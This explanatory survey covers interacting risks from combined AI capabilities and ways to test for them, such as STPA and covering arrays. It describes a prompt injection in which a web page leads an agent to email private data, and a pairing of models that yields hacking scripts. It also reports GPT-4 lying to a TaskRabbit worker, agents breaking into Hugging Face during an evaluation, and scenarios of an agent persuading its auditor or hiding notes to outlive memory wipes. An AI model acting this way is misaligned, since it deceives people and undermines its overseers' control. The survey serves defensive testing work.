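# Detecting interacting risks from several AI capabilities before and after deployment

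## What compound risks are and where they can be found

A compound risk is a risk of harm that depends on two or more parts of an AI system acting together. Each part may look acceptable alone, as when a tool works as its maker intended and a user has good reason to grant a permission. Developers, outside testers and regulators look for these risks before a system's release by listing combinations of parts and testing them. After release, they check records of how people use the system.

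*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a risk that arises when an agent, an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, has three capabilities. It can read a user's private files, read web pages written by strangers, and send messages. An attacker writes on a web page that the agent should look up the user's private data and email it to him. When the user asks for a summary of that page, the agent's language model receives her request and the attacker's text as one continuous stream, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions come from whom. There is a good chance that it will follow the attacker's instructions as well as the user's.

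This theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three permissions. Without access to private files, it has nothing worth stealing. If it never reads strangers' text, the attacker cannot give it instructions. If it cannot send data out, it may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the data won't reach him.

Willison listed products in which researchers had found the flaw in the previous few weeks, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and a GitHub tool. He also listed fourteen earlier cases, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023, and by 2026 he had filed 30 blog posts under this heading. The GitHub tool supplied all three ingredients by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, access private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code. Vendors mostly fixed their products by blocking the route through which data could leave. That does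 not help a user who connects tools from several makers, because she can recreate the combination without any of the makers knowing.

### Components and tests

A component is one capability, tool, permission, model, safeguard or failure mode considered separately. Willison counts three components and treats the model's tendency to follow instructions from any source as the background fact that makes them dangerous. One could count that tendency as a fourth. The number of components in a risk therefore depends partly on what the analyst takes for granted, and testers can easily leave out a component that everybody takes for granted.

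An isolated test exercises one component while the others are absent or stay fixed. For example, a tester might check that the mail tool sends messages only to the address in the command, and the tool would pass. A combined test lets two or more components act on each other. The tester might plant a hostile web page, put a fake password among the private files and watch whether the system leaks the password. The interaction effect is the part of a harm rate that the components' separate effects do not account for. Operational experience is what people learn from real use, whether inside a company or among the public.

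Interactions come in four kinds.

- Capability with capability: a model that is good at breaking into computers and also good at deceiving people can enter a network and then talk its way past the employee who notices.
- Capability with tool or permission: a model that knows chemistry can obtain a substance once it also has a tool that places orders.
- Failure with failure: one fault starts a fire while another silences the fire alarm, an example from the encyclopedia article *Normal Accidents*.
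- Model with model: an agent from one company passes a task to an agent from another, each follows its own rules, and the pair does something that neither set of rules would have allowed.

In real cases, the capabilities behind a compound risk often come from more than one source. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) expects the most dangerous cases to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and points out that a user, a hired crowdworker or another AI system can supply a capability the model lacks. A test of the model alone could therefore correctly find that it can't cause the harm by itself, but still poorly predict what people will do with it.

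Interactions between models also raise a legal difficulty. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns of risks from "unsafe combinations of safe components". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), when agents from several providers hand work to one another, each provider must manage the risks of its own system, but no EU instrument specifies how to combine their assessments into one for the whole chain.

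### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than AI. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow summarised a theory he had published in 1984 and developed from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators would have easily handled any one of these failures alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

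Perrow called this a system accident, in contrast to the far more common component-failure accident, which better design or management could have prevented. He held that systems are prone to it when they have both complex interactions, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot quickly understand, and tight coupling, meaning that one failure brings on the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to follow. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, but there is time to fix the problems they cause. A nuclear plant has both properties, and so, arguably, does Willison's agent, because text from any source can influence any action and the agent may send the email before the user has read her summary.

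Perrow's theory explains fewer accidents than people sometimes assume. He did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, emphasises training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate. Sagan also argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good, which is a reason to count safeguards among a system's components.

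OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document from 2023, is an early treatment of compound risks from language models and has a section on interactions with other systems. Part of it describes red teaming, an open-ended search by people or AI systems for ways a system can do harm. One red teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the web, searching scientific papers, looking up molecules, planning chemical synthesis and checking whether a supplier sells a given compound. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, GPT-4 used these tools to find alternative compounds that were available to buy. OpenAI warned that the same chain of tools could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

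The red teamer then tried to buy one of the chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the red teamer's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made a mistake or had known that the buyer was a university researcher. Either way, the supplier's check was part of the risk, and testing GPT-4 alone would not have covered it.

The system card also shows why testers look at more than the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested GPT-4 at OpenAI's invitation, put the model into a simple loop in which it could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. This loop is a harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. Putting an unchanged model in a new harness creates a new set of components.

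In one of ARC's tasks, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. Most of the messages in this trajectory (the full sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions on a task) look ordinary on their own, and a reader can see the deception only by comparing the model's reasoning with its reply. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own, but it did not have access to the final model or permission to train the model further for the task.

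### Components a harm needs and components that make it worse

The theft in Willison's example needs all three permissions. Perrow found that industrial catastrophes also need several conditions at once. A chemical leak can kill thousands, as at Bhopal in India, only if there is a large volume of toxic material, the wind blows in the right direction, people nearby have had no warning, and the emergency response is inadequate. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States in 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential but happened without the other conditions.

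Some components of a compound risk make harm more likely but are not necessary for it. Perrow put production pressure in this group for system accidents. Pressure makes small failures more frequent, so they have more chances to interact.

If a harm needs every component, testing the components separately will never produce it, and removing any one of them ends the risk. If a component only makes a harm worse, separate tests of the others may already show some harm, and removing that component lowers the rate without bringing it to zero. A safeguard that works most of the time also only lowers the rate. Vendors sell filters that they claim stop 95% of attacks on agents, a rate Willison calls a failing grade in web security. Such a filter would make theft rarer, but it would leave all three permissions in place, and an attacker could still reword the instruction and try again.

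Whether a component is essential to a risk or only increases it also depends on the harm in question. An agent that can read private files and share data externally could send a confidential document to the wrong person without an attacker. Access to untrusted web pages therefore only increases the general risk of leaks, but it is essential for a stranger to steal data through a web page.

Studying a single accident cannot show which combination of conditions caused it. Perrow complained that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, without visiting plants that had both conditions but no accident. Those visits might reveal that the harm also required a condition C that nobody had noticed.

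### Before and after deployment

Testing plans usually distinguish clearly between the periods before and after deployment. In Shevlane's scheme, for instance, the developer evaluates a model during training, outsiders examine it before deployment, and evaluation continues afterwards. The distinction is less clear when a company runs a model internally. Employees may give it real code, real documents and permission to run programs before any customer has access to it. The model then looks undeployed from outside the company, but it is already deployed for anyone whose files it can reach.

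Tests can also affect the outside world. The model ARC tested wrote to a real worker, a real supplier shipped the red teamer's parcel, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that a system assessed under restricted access may present different risks once it has more powerful tools, other users or a different institution around it. It is therefore more useful to ask what a model can reach and who is monitoring it than whether it has been released to the public. A company can gather operational experience from its own staff's use before any release, if someone saves and reads the trajectories.

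### Four positions on how to find compound risks

People who work on these risks disagree about how much they can conclude from each source of evidence. One view is that tests of the parts suffice if the reasoning from the parts to the whole is sound. This avoids testing every combination, and ten components already make 45 pairs and 120 triples. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, praised modular designs, in which a failure in one module does not spread to the next, partly because engineers can test independent modules without testing the whole system. Willison's advice to users relies on similar reasoning. Someone who knows that an agent has no outward channel can conclude that it cannot send her data to a thief, without testing it on thousands of hostile web pages. Shevlane applies a cautious version to capabilities, treating a system as highly dangerous if its capabilities would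 be sufficient for extreme harm if someone misused it or its own aims were bad.

All of this assumes that the parts affect each other only where the designer thinks they do. That assumption is less reliable with language models. The model processes everything as one stream of text, so a web page and a mail tool that share no code can still interact.

Another position is that parts should be tested together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international standard on risk vocabulary already defines a source of risk as something that can give rise to risk alone or in combination. The paper finds that existing techniques capture complex interactions poorly and that most assessments examine isolated models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also criticizes methods that examine capabilities one at a time. *Exploring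 the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for this criticism. In its runs with several hazards, 18.9% of the failure modes appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. However, there are too many combinations to test them all, which is also why testing parts separately is attractive, and a combined test covers only the components that somebody thought to include.

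Others conclude that some interactions will appear only in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities and tendencies after deployment, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often assess models early, while many serious harms emerge only when other companies build the models into products and large numbers of people use them. OpenAI took this view in 2023, when it wrote that it had applied lessons from earlier deployments and expected to learn more from GPT-4's. Willison's list of affected products gives this view some support, since all of them had reached users. But the flaws were reported by researchers who had attacked the released products to look for them, and did not come to light through ordinary use.

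The remaining position is that learning from use comes too late for the gravest harms. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends dangerous-capability tests and red teaming before deployment, limits set in advance, and a way to roll back or shut down the system. For frequent harms that spread quickly, it gives priority to prompt response. The Bhopal disaster also supports testing before deployment. Hundreds of chemical plants with similar potential for catastrophe had run for decades without a disaster on that scale, so a long record without catastrophe was weak evidence that they were safe. The 17 American releases were better evidence of the risk, but only after someone had counted them.

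This last view is compatible with the claim that some interactions appear only in use. If both are right, some harms will escape every test and then be impossible to undo. Perrow's answer for nuclear plants was that society should give up a system if it could cause a catastrophe and nobody could redesign it into separate modules.

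## Listing the interactions to test

Testers have to choose which components to include in a combined test, and the number of choices grows quickly. A tutorial by NIST (2019), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the example of ten effects that can each be on or off. Ten such components have 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,024 complete configurations. Each additional component doubles the number of configurations, so 20 components have about a million and 30 have about a billion.

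When a system has very few components, testers can try every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports running a small language model on 100 questions with each of the 32 combinations of five agent components. The model scored 0.210 out of 1 with all five components on and 0.284 with only one particular component on. These scores measure accuracy, not harm, but they illustrate a problem for safety testing too. A system can behave quite differently with all its components on than with fewer, so testing the full product does not cover the smaller configurations that some customers will use.

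For larger systems, evaluators can reason about how harm could occur and test the combinations they identify. They can also design their tests so that each run covers many combinations.

### Finding combinations through hazard analysis

According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but Mylius (2025) found no description of a systematic method in them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, he tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in industries such as aviation and rail to identify how a system could become unsafe even when every part works as designed.

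Mylius applied STPA to an agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can read and write files in a code repository and use a web browser. Other models check its work, and a human auditor must approve anything they flag as suspicious.

The analyst starts with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for the system want to avoid. Mylius lists six, including fines and damage to the company's reputation, and works through the loss of intellectual property. The analyst then identifies hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard here is that the agent sends sensitive data to someone outside the company. Reversing it gives the safety constraint that the agent must not send sensitive data out.

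The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who can direct or restrain whom and what information comes back. In a simplified version, an employee gives the agent a task, and the agent requests files and web pages. The harness sends suspicious work to the auditor, and the auditor returns a verdict. A safety team can shut the agent down. Because the diagram includes people, programs and models, the analyst is less likely to assume that the auditor sits outside the system and always works.

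Any command in the diagram may turn out to be an unsafe control action, meaning that it leads to a hazard in some context. The analyst considers four ways in which this could happen. For the harness's request for an audit, they are:

- The harness does not request an audit of work that is suspicious enough to need one.
- The harness requests an audit, but the auditor approves malicious work.
- The request reaches the auditor after the agent's code has already run.
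- The request stays open for so long that other work piles up behind it.

Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. For example, the auditor might approve malicious code because the agent has persuaded him that it is safe. This requires that the agent can show him persuasive text, that he is open to persuasion, and that nothing else checks his decision. A tester can turn the scenario into a combined test by showing auditors the same malicious code with and without the agent's explanation.

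Another of Mylius's scenarios combines a permission with a safeguard. The harness wipes the agent's memory between tasks to stop it from developing a plan over several sessions. However, the agent is allowed to write files, so it could hide notes in them for its next session. The memory wipe and the file permission could each pass a test in isolation.

Mylius compared his results with an earlier safety case for the same system, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. STPA identified technical, human and organisational factors that the safety case had not made explicit. In one scenario, the safety team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the company wants the work finished. The comparison is only modest evidence for STPA, since the safety case was a sketch that did not aim to be complete and Mylius analysed a description of a system rather than a running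 one. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same factors. Google has tried STPA on real services, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google judged that doing the analysis at the start would likely have prevented at least four major incidents.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a similar coding agent. One unsafe control action they identify is a shutdown command that comes after the agent has done harm, because the company's procedure is slow or the warning was stuck in a queue. They caution that different analysts could plausibly draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards.

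They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for harm that builds up through ordinary variations in how people and machines work. Over several months, a company might grant exceptions to its permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every check. Analysts are unlikely to find this combination by looking at the system on the day of release. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not tell whether any company's checks were weakening in this way.

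### Covering many combinations in a few runs

STPA finds only the scenarios that analysts think of. Combinatorial testing covers every combination up to a chosen size, whether or not testers have reason to suspect it. Testers use a covering array, a table in which each row is a test run and each column is a component. In an array for pairs, any two columns contain all four possible settings: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. The method needs few runs because each run tests one setting of every pair at once, which is 45 pairs for ten components.

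*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) explains how to build the smallest array for pairs. For ten components, the array has six runs. All components are off in the first run. Each component is on in three of the other five runs, and no two share the same three. There are ten ways to choose three runs from five, one for each component.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
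|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| 3 | on | on | on | off | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| 4 | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |
| 6 | off | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | on |

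This works for any two components. Both are off in run 1. Each is on in three of the other five runs, and three plus three is more than five, so they are on together at least once. No two components are on in exactly the same three runs, so each is also on at least once while the other is off.

These six runs can still miss a harm that needs three components. Suppose A is access to private files, B is access to web pages and J is permission to send messages. The data theft that Willison described needs all three. No run in the table has A, B and J all on, so the theft could not happen in any of the tests. Of the 120 possible triples, 30 are never all on in the same run.

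*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) includes an array that covers every setting of every triple in 13 runs. Lawrence and colleagues give the exact minimum as 12. The next table uses their 2011 figures to show how the minimum grows for ten components.

| Size of combination | Number of combinations | Settings to cover | Fewest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 180 | 6 |
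| 3 | 120 | 960 | 12 |
| 4 | 210 | 3,360 | 24 |
| 5 | 252 | 8,064 | 48 to 56 |
| 6 | 210 | 13,440 | 96 to 116 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

A single run with all ten components on would include every pair and triple, but it would miss harms that occur only when a component is off. If an approval step would stop the data theft, for example, the theft requires three permissions to be on and the approval step to be off. Only an array that covers every combination of four settings is certain to include this case.

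Adding components to an array requires relatively few extra tests. Seven tests are enough to cover all pairs of settings for up to 15 on/off components. Components with more than two settings require more tests, but still far fewer than exhaustive testing. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker describe a control system with 20 sensors that can each show ten values, which gives 10<sup>20</sup> configurations, but 180 tests can cover all pairs of values. Choosing tests at random takes more of them. To cover all triples of settings for ten components with four settings each, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker needed 151 planned tests, compared with about 914 random ones.

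### How many factors real software failures need

Records of past software failures offer some guidance on how large a combination to test. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. In the NASA system, 67% of the failures needed only one factor to trigger them, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six.

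NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST recommends testing all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect. Testing only pairs is less reliable. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pairwise tests could find between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the study. When researchers inserted faults into an aircraft collision-avoidance program, pairwise tests found 53% of them, while tests of combinations of up to five factors found them all.

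The data do not support the idea that failures in released products need more factors than failures in development, even though testing should have removed the simple ones before release. The medical devices were already on the market, yet tests of all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws for which there was enough information. However, only 109 of 342 recalls had enough information, which weakens this evidence. A failure that needs eight factors would rarely occur and would be hard to explain, so it might never enter the records in a usable form. On the other hand, some of the most complex failures may have been simpler than they appear, because the researchers assumed that more factors were necessary when browser and server reports were unclear.

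### Applying these methods to language models

All of these systems were conventional software. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial tests of deep learning systems also assume that most failures involve few factors. Testers have used the arrays to produce varied inputs, but they cannot use them to predict how an interaction will change a model's behaviour.

Free text is especially hard to test because a covering array requires a fixed list of settings. Testers can sort possible requests into classes and test one example from each, assuming that the others in its class would give the same result. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo consider this assumption reasonable in many cases. It is weaker for language models because a small change in wording can change how a model acts.

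The choice of classes also determines what the array covers. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) discusses this for models that answer questions about pictures. If testers treat each altered image and each altered question as its own setting, they must try every altered image with every altered question to cover all pairs. If they instead list the type and strength of each alteration as separate factors, a smaller array can cover all pairs of factors, but some altered images may never appear with some altered questions.

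In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the list of tests. The model first proposed sequences of tool calls that a user might trigger and explained how each could go wrong. For example, a search might return two people with the same name, and the agent might pick one without asking. The model then wrote concrete cases with different users, such as a finance director running a payroll. These users were not malicious, so the tests covered harm that could arise in ordinary work.

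Chen and colleagues estimated how much existing tests had missed by turning the cases in three agent-safety benchmarks into short rules and adding these to the agent's instructions. The agent still acted unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases their model wrote. This percentage cannot be a share of all possible unsafe interactions, which they describe as unbounded. It also depends on another model's judgement of what was unsafe, and on how well the agents followed the added rules. The main comparison used small models from 2024, so the percentage may differ for current ones.

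Random outputs cause a different problem. A covering array includes each setting at least once, which is enough for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. But an agent may cause harm in one attempt out of twenty, and a single run will usually miss it. Testers therefore need to repeat each run. Repeating 12 runs 50 times each produces 600 trajectories, and someone has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong in each one. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker call the need to know the correct result the oracle problem, and suggest looking for crashes as the easiest solution. That would not detect the data theft, because it doesn't cause a crash.

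An agent may also leave an available tool unused. A run with both the browser and the mail tool switched on tests the two together only if the agent uses both, so testers need to check the trajectory. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes measuring the share of available tools that an agent calls during testing. The paper acknowledges that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones.

Ordinary covering arrays also ignore the order of events. An agent that reads a hostile web page and then opens a private file might steal the file's contents. If it opens the file first, it might have finished with the file by the time it reads the page. The same components are switched on in both cases. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. There are also far more sequences than configurations. Ten actions can occur in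 more than 3.6 million orders, even if each happens only once. STPA handles order better because the analyst considers whether each command could come too early or too late.

None of these methods can cover a component that nobody has listed. As an interviewee told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, combinatorial testing works only if testers first identify the inputs and their possible values. An analyst using STPA can likewise leave a component out of the control structure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives the example that analysts usually omit the AI tools that help them with hazard analysis. When the researchers applied STPA to such a tool, they found further hazards, such as someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool sending out a report that still contained known errors.

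### Ranking the combinations

Even a good list will usually contain more combinations than there is time to test. Ziosi and colleagues favour a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but the probability of a compound risk is hard to estimate before people have used the system. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because, they argued, estimates from public information would look more precise than they were. They left the ranking to developers with records of incidents, monitoring and reviews.

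A developer without such records can still rank the interactions roughly, using exposure in place of probability. Exposure means how often the components are present together and how many people could trigger them. For accidental harms, the developer can count the accounts or tasks in which all the components are switched on. For deliberate attacks, who can reach the system matters more, because an attacker will look for the few accounts with a dangerous combination.

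Severity should come first in the ranking. STPA helps because the analyst records which hazards and losses each unsafe control action could lead to. A team that cares most about stolen data can pick out the actions that could lead to it and write detailed scenarios only for those. Among combinations of similar severity, the team can put those with the greatest exposure first. A few broad categories are enough for this ranking, and scores with decimal places would imply more precision than the team has.

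Ease of testing should affect when a test happens, but should not push a severe risk off the list. Multiplying all three scores together would have this effect, because a very low score for ease could cancel out a high score for severity. For the research agent, a ranking might lead to the following plan:

- **Data theft through a web page:** The harm is severe, anyone who can publish a page can attempt it, and a tester can set it up in an afternoon with a fake password. This test comes first.
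- **An agent that persuades its auditor:** The harm is equally severe, but it can occur only in work that reaches an auditor. The test requires human participants, so the team should start recruiting them early.
- **Hidden notes that survive a memory wipe:** This could also do severe harm, but a convincing test would need many sessions. If there is no time for one, the team can give the agent an empty file space for each task, which removes the component that the scenario depends on.
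- **Two document tools that corrupt each other's formatting:** This is common and easy to test but does little harm, so a routine covering array is sufficient.

The team can then use any remaining runs for a covering array over all the listed components, in case the analysts have overlooked a combination. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers often order such tests when they can run only some of them. If the team can't finish the array for an agent, it makes sense to begin with the rows that have the most dangerous permissions on and the most safeguards off.

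## Comparing parts tested alone with parts tested together

Testers often have results for each component alone by the time they choose which ones to combine. Isolated tests require fewer resources than combined ones, so developers want to learn as much from them as they can. They may draw three kinds of inference from the results, which are not equally reliable. They may conclude that a risk is absent because the system lacks something the harm needs. They may multiply the success rates of separate steps to estimate how often an agent would complete a whole dangerous task. Or they may conclude that a system is safe because all its parts are.

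### Ruling out a risk because a component is missing

A harm that needs several components cannot happen if one is missing, but a component that appears to be missing may be available from another source. A person can supply an ability that the model lacks, as the TaskRabbit worker did for GPT-4. A tool can also supply one if it has more uses than its name suggests. For example, an agent without a mail tool may still be able to send data out by requesting a web address that contains the data.

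A second model can also supply what the first lacks. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that usually answers them but often can't complete them. The capable model received only harmless requests, so it had nothing to refuse and produced nothing harmful.

One of their tasks, tested on 300 cases, was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They ran each model alone with a single request, and again with the work divided into steps, to check whether the division itself explained the results. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the capable models, succeeded in 0% of cases either way.

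| Weaker model | Alone | Alone, work divided | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Tested alone, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus would both have looked nearly harmless on this task, but Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B would not, since each succeeded about a quarter of the time. Combining models also raised success rates on other tasks. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral alone succeeded in 10.8% of cases, Claude 3 Opus alone in 1.5%, and the two together in 21.5%. For explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, neither image model exceeded 2% alone, but the pair reached 30%.

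GPT-4 graded the programs and scripts, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the jump from about 3% to 43% is probably too large for grading errors to explain. Jones and colleagues did not try every way of getting past the capable models' refusals, and they accept that a determined attacker might have done as well with a single model on some tasks. Success generally rose as either model in the pair improved, so rates from these older models are a poor guide to what current pairs can do.

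A developer can therefore say that its own model lacks a component, but the model's users may gain that component when another company releases a model. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

### Multiplying the success rates of separate steps

Suppose a dangerous task has five steps, and an agent completes each one in 80% of isolated tests. If the steps succeed or fail independently of each other, the agent would complete the whole task about 33% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). The isolated rates do not show whether the steps are independent, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

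Suppose each of the five steps fails in 20 of 100 attempts at the task. If they all fail in the same 20 attempts, the other 80 succeed. If each step fails in a different 20, no attempt succeeds. In general, the task can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. Its lowest possible success rate is 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure rates, or zero if that sum exceeds 100%. Two steps that each succeed 80% of the time therefore give a range of 60% to 80%, and each further step at 80% lowers the minimum by 20 percentage points until it reaches zero at five steps.

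Steps in a dangerous task often share a cause of success, and multiplying their separate success rates then underestimates how often the whole task succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden condition holds in a proportion *r* of campaigns. Every step in a campaign succeeds if the condition holds and fails if it doesn't. Each step tested alone succeeds at rate *r*, and so does the whole two-step task, but multiplication predicts *r*<sup>2</sup>. If *r* is 10%, the predicted rate is 1% and the true rate is ten times higher. Refusals could have this effect if a model agrees to help in one conversation out of ten and then carries out every step it is asked for.

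Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also work out when the product is at least a safe upper limit for one pass through the task. The agent must have no way to skip a step or take another route, and its chance of success at each step must be no higher than in the isolated test, whatever has happened before. Meeting this limit on average is not enough, as the example of the hidden condition shows. Isolated tests usually start from a situation the tester has prepared, so they cannot rule out that the agent would find it easier to continue from a situation it reached itself, because it remembers what worked.

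Retries also affect the chance of completing a task. If a task has two steps, each with a 1% chance of success, one pass through both succeeds 0.01% of the time. With ten attempts at individual steps, an agent has about a 0.09% chance of finishing if every failure sends it back to the beginning, and about a 0.43% chance if it keeps its progress. An agent that can save files between attempts is closer to the higher number.

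Multiplying success rates on the parts can also overestimate success on the whole. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 354 maths problems that another model had divided into intermediate steps. They counted a step as solved if a model got it right in at least one of eight tries. In 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, a model solved every tested step alone but failed the whole problem in every try, even when given the list of steps and all their answers. Removing problems with suspected grading errors reduced the range to 24% to 37%. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight tries but failed the whole problem all eight times when given both answers.

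These percentages come from problems the researchers selected because a base model had shown this pattern on them, so the gap would be smaller in an ordinary collection of problems. The researchers also did not test the last step separately, in which the model combines the intermediate results, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Some of the models may have been bad at that step. If so, the mistake was treating the tested steps as a complete list of what the task required.

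### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a capability hypergraph to give a formal counterexample to the claim that safe parts always make a safe system. In an ordinary graph of capabilities, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. In a hypergraph, an arrow can start from several capabilities at once, and the agent needs all of them to obtain the capability it points to.

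To find out what an agent can reach, the analyst starts with the capabilities it has, adds everything that the arrows from them lead to, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The result is the agent's closure. In this model, the agent is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden outcomes.

Spera's proof needs three items and one arrow. The items are the ability to read a payroll file (*u*<sub>1</sub>), the ability to send messages outside the company (*u*<sub>2</sub>), and the forbidden outcome that payroll data leaves the company (*f*). The arrow leads from *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> together to *f*.

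| Agents in the system | Capabilities at the start | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent | *u*<sub>1</sub> | *u*<sub>1</sub> | Yes |
| Mail agent | *u*<sub>2</sub> | *u*<sub>2</sub> | Yes |
| Both, sharing what they have | *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> | *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *f* | No |

Each agent passes when tested alone because it lacks one of the two capabilities that the arrow requires, but the pair has both. If the arrow required three capabilities, as in Willison's example, testing pairs would not be enough either.

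The proof also shows that separate checks are sufficient if every arrow starts from a single capability, because anything two agents can then reach together is something one of them could already reach alone. Spera acknowledges that researchers in logic programming and computer security already knew that conditions joined by "and" behave this way. The paper's contribution is to apply this mathematics to agents and provide methods for checking a particular system. Computing a closure is fast even for a large hypergraph, so an analyst who knows all the arrows can check the combined system without running it.

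In practice, nobody has a complete list of the arrows. The basic model also shows only whether an outcome is reachable, not how often an agent would bring it about. In Spera's model, removing a component from a safe system always leaves it safe, which is wrong if the component is a safeguard such as an approval step. An analyst can get around this by listing "no approval step" as a separate component.

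To see whether real tasks have this structure, Spera examined 900 trajectories from two public collections of tasks for agents with several tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier results together. For instance, an agent booking a trip may need the traveller's profile, the available flights and the available hotels before it can choose the cheapest combination. The rate was 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. A program identified most of these dependencies in the first collection, and people checked a sample of its output. Tests on two more collections were still pending.

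The 42.6% is the share of ordinary tasks that have joint requirements, so the condition in the proof is common, but nearly all of these tasks may be harmless. The figure doesn't measure how often the condition leads to a forbidden outcome. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to answer part of that question in *When Safe Skills Collide*, for a public registry of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities, such as reading expense reports.

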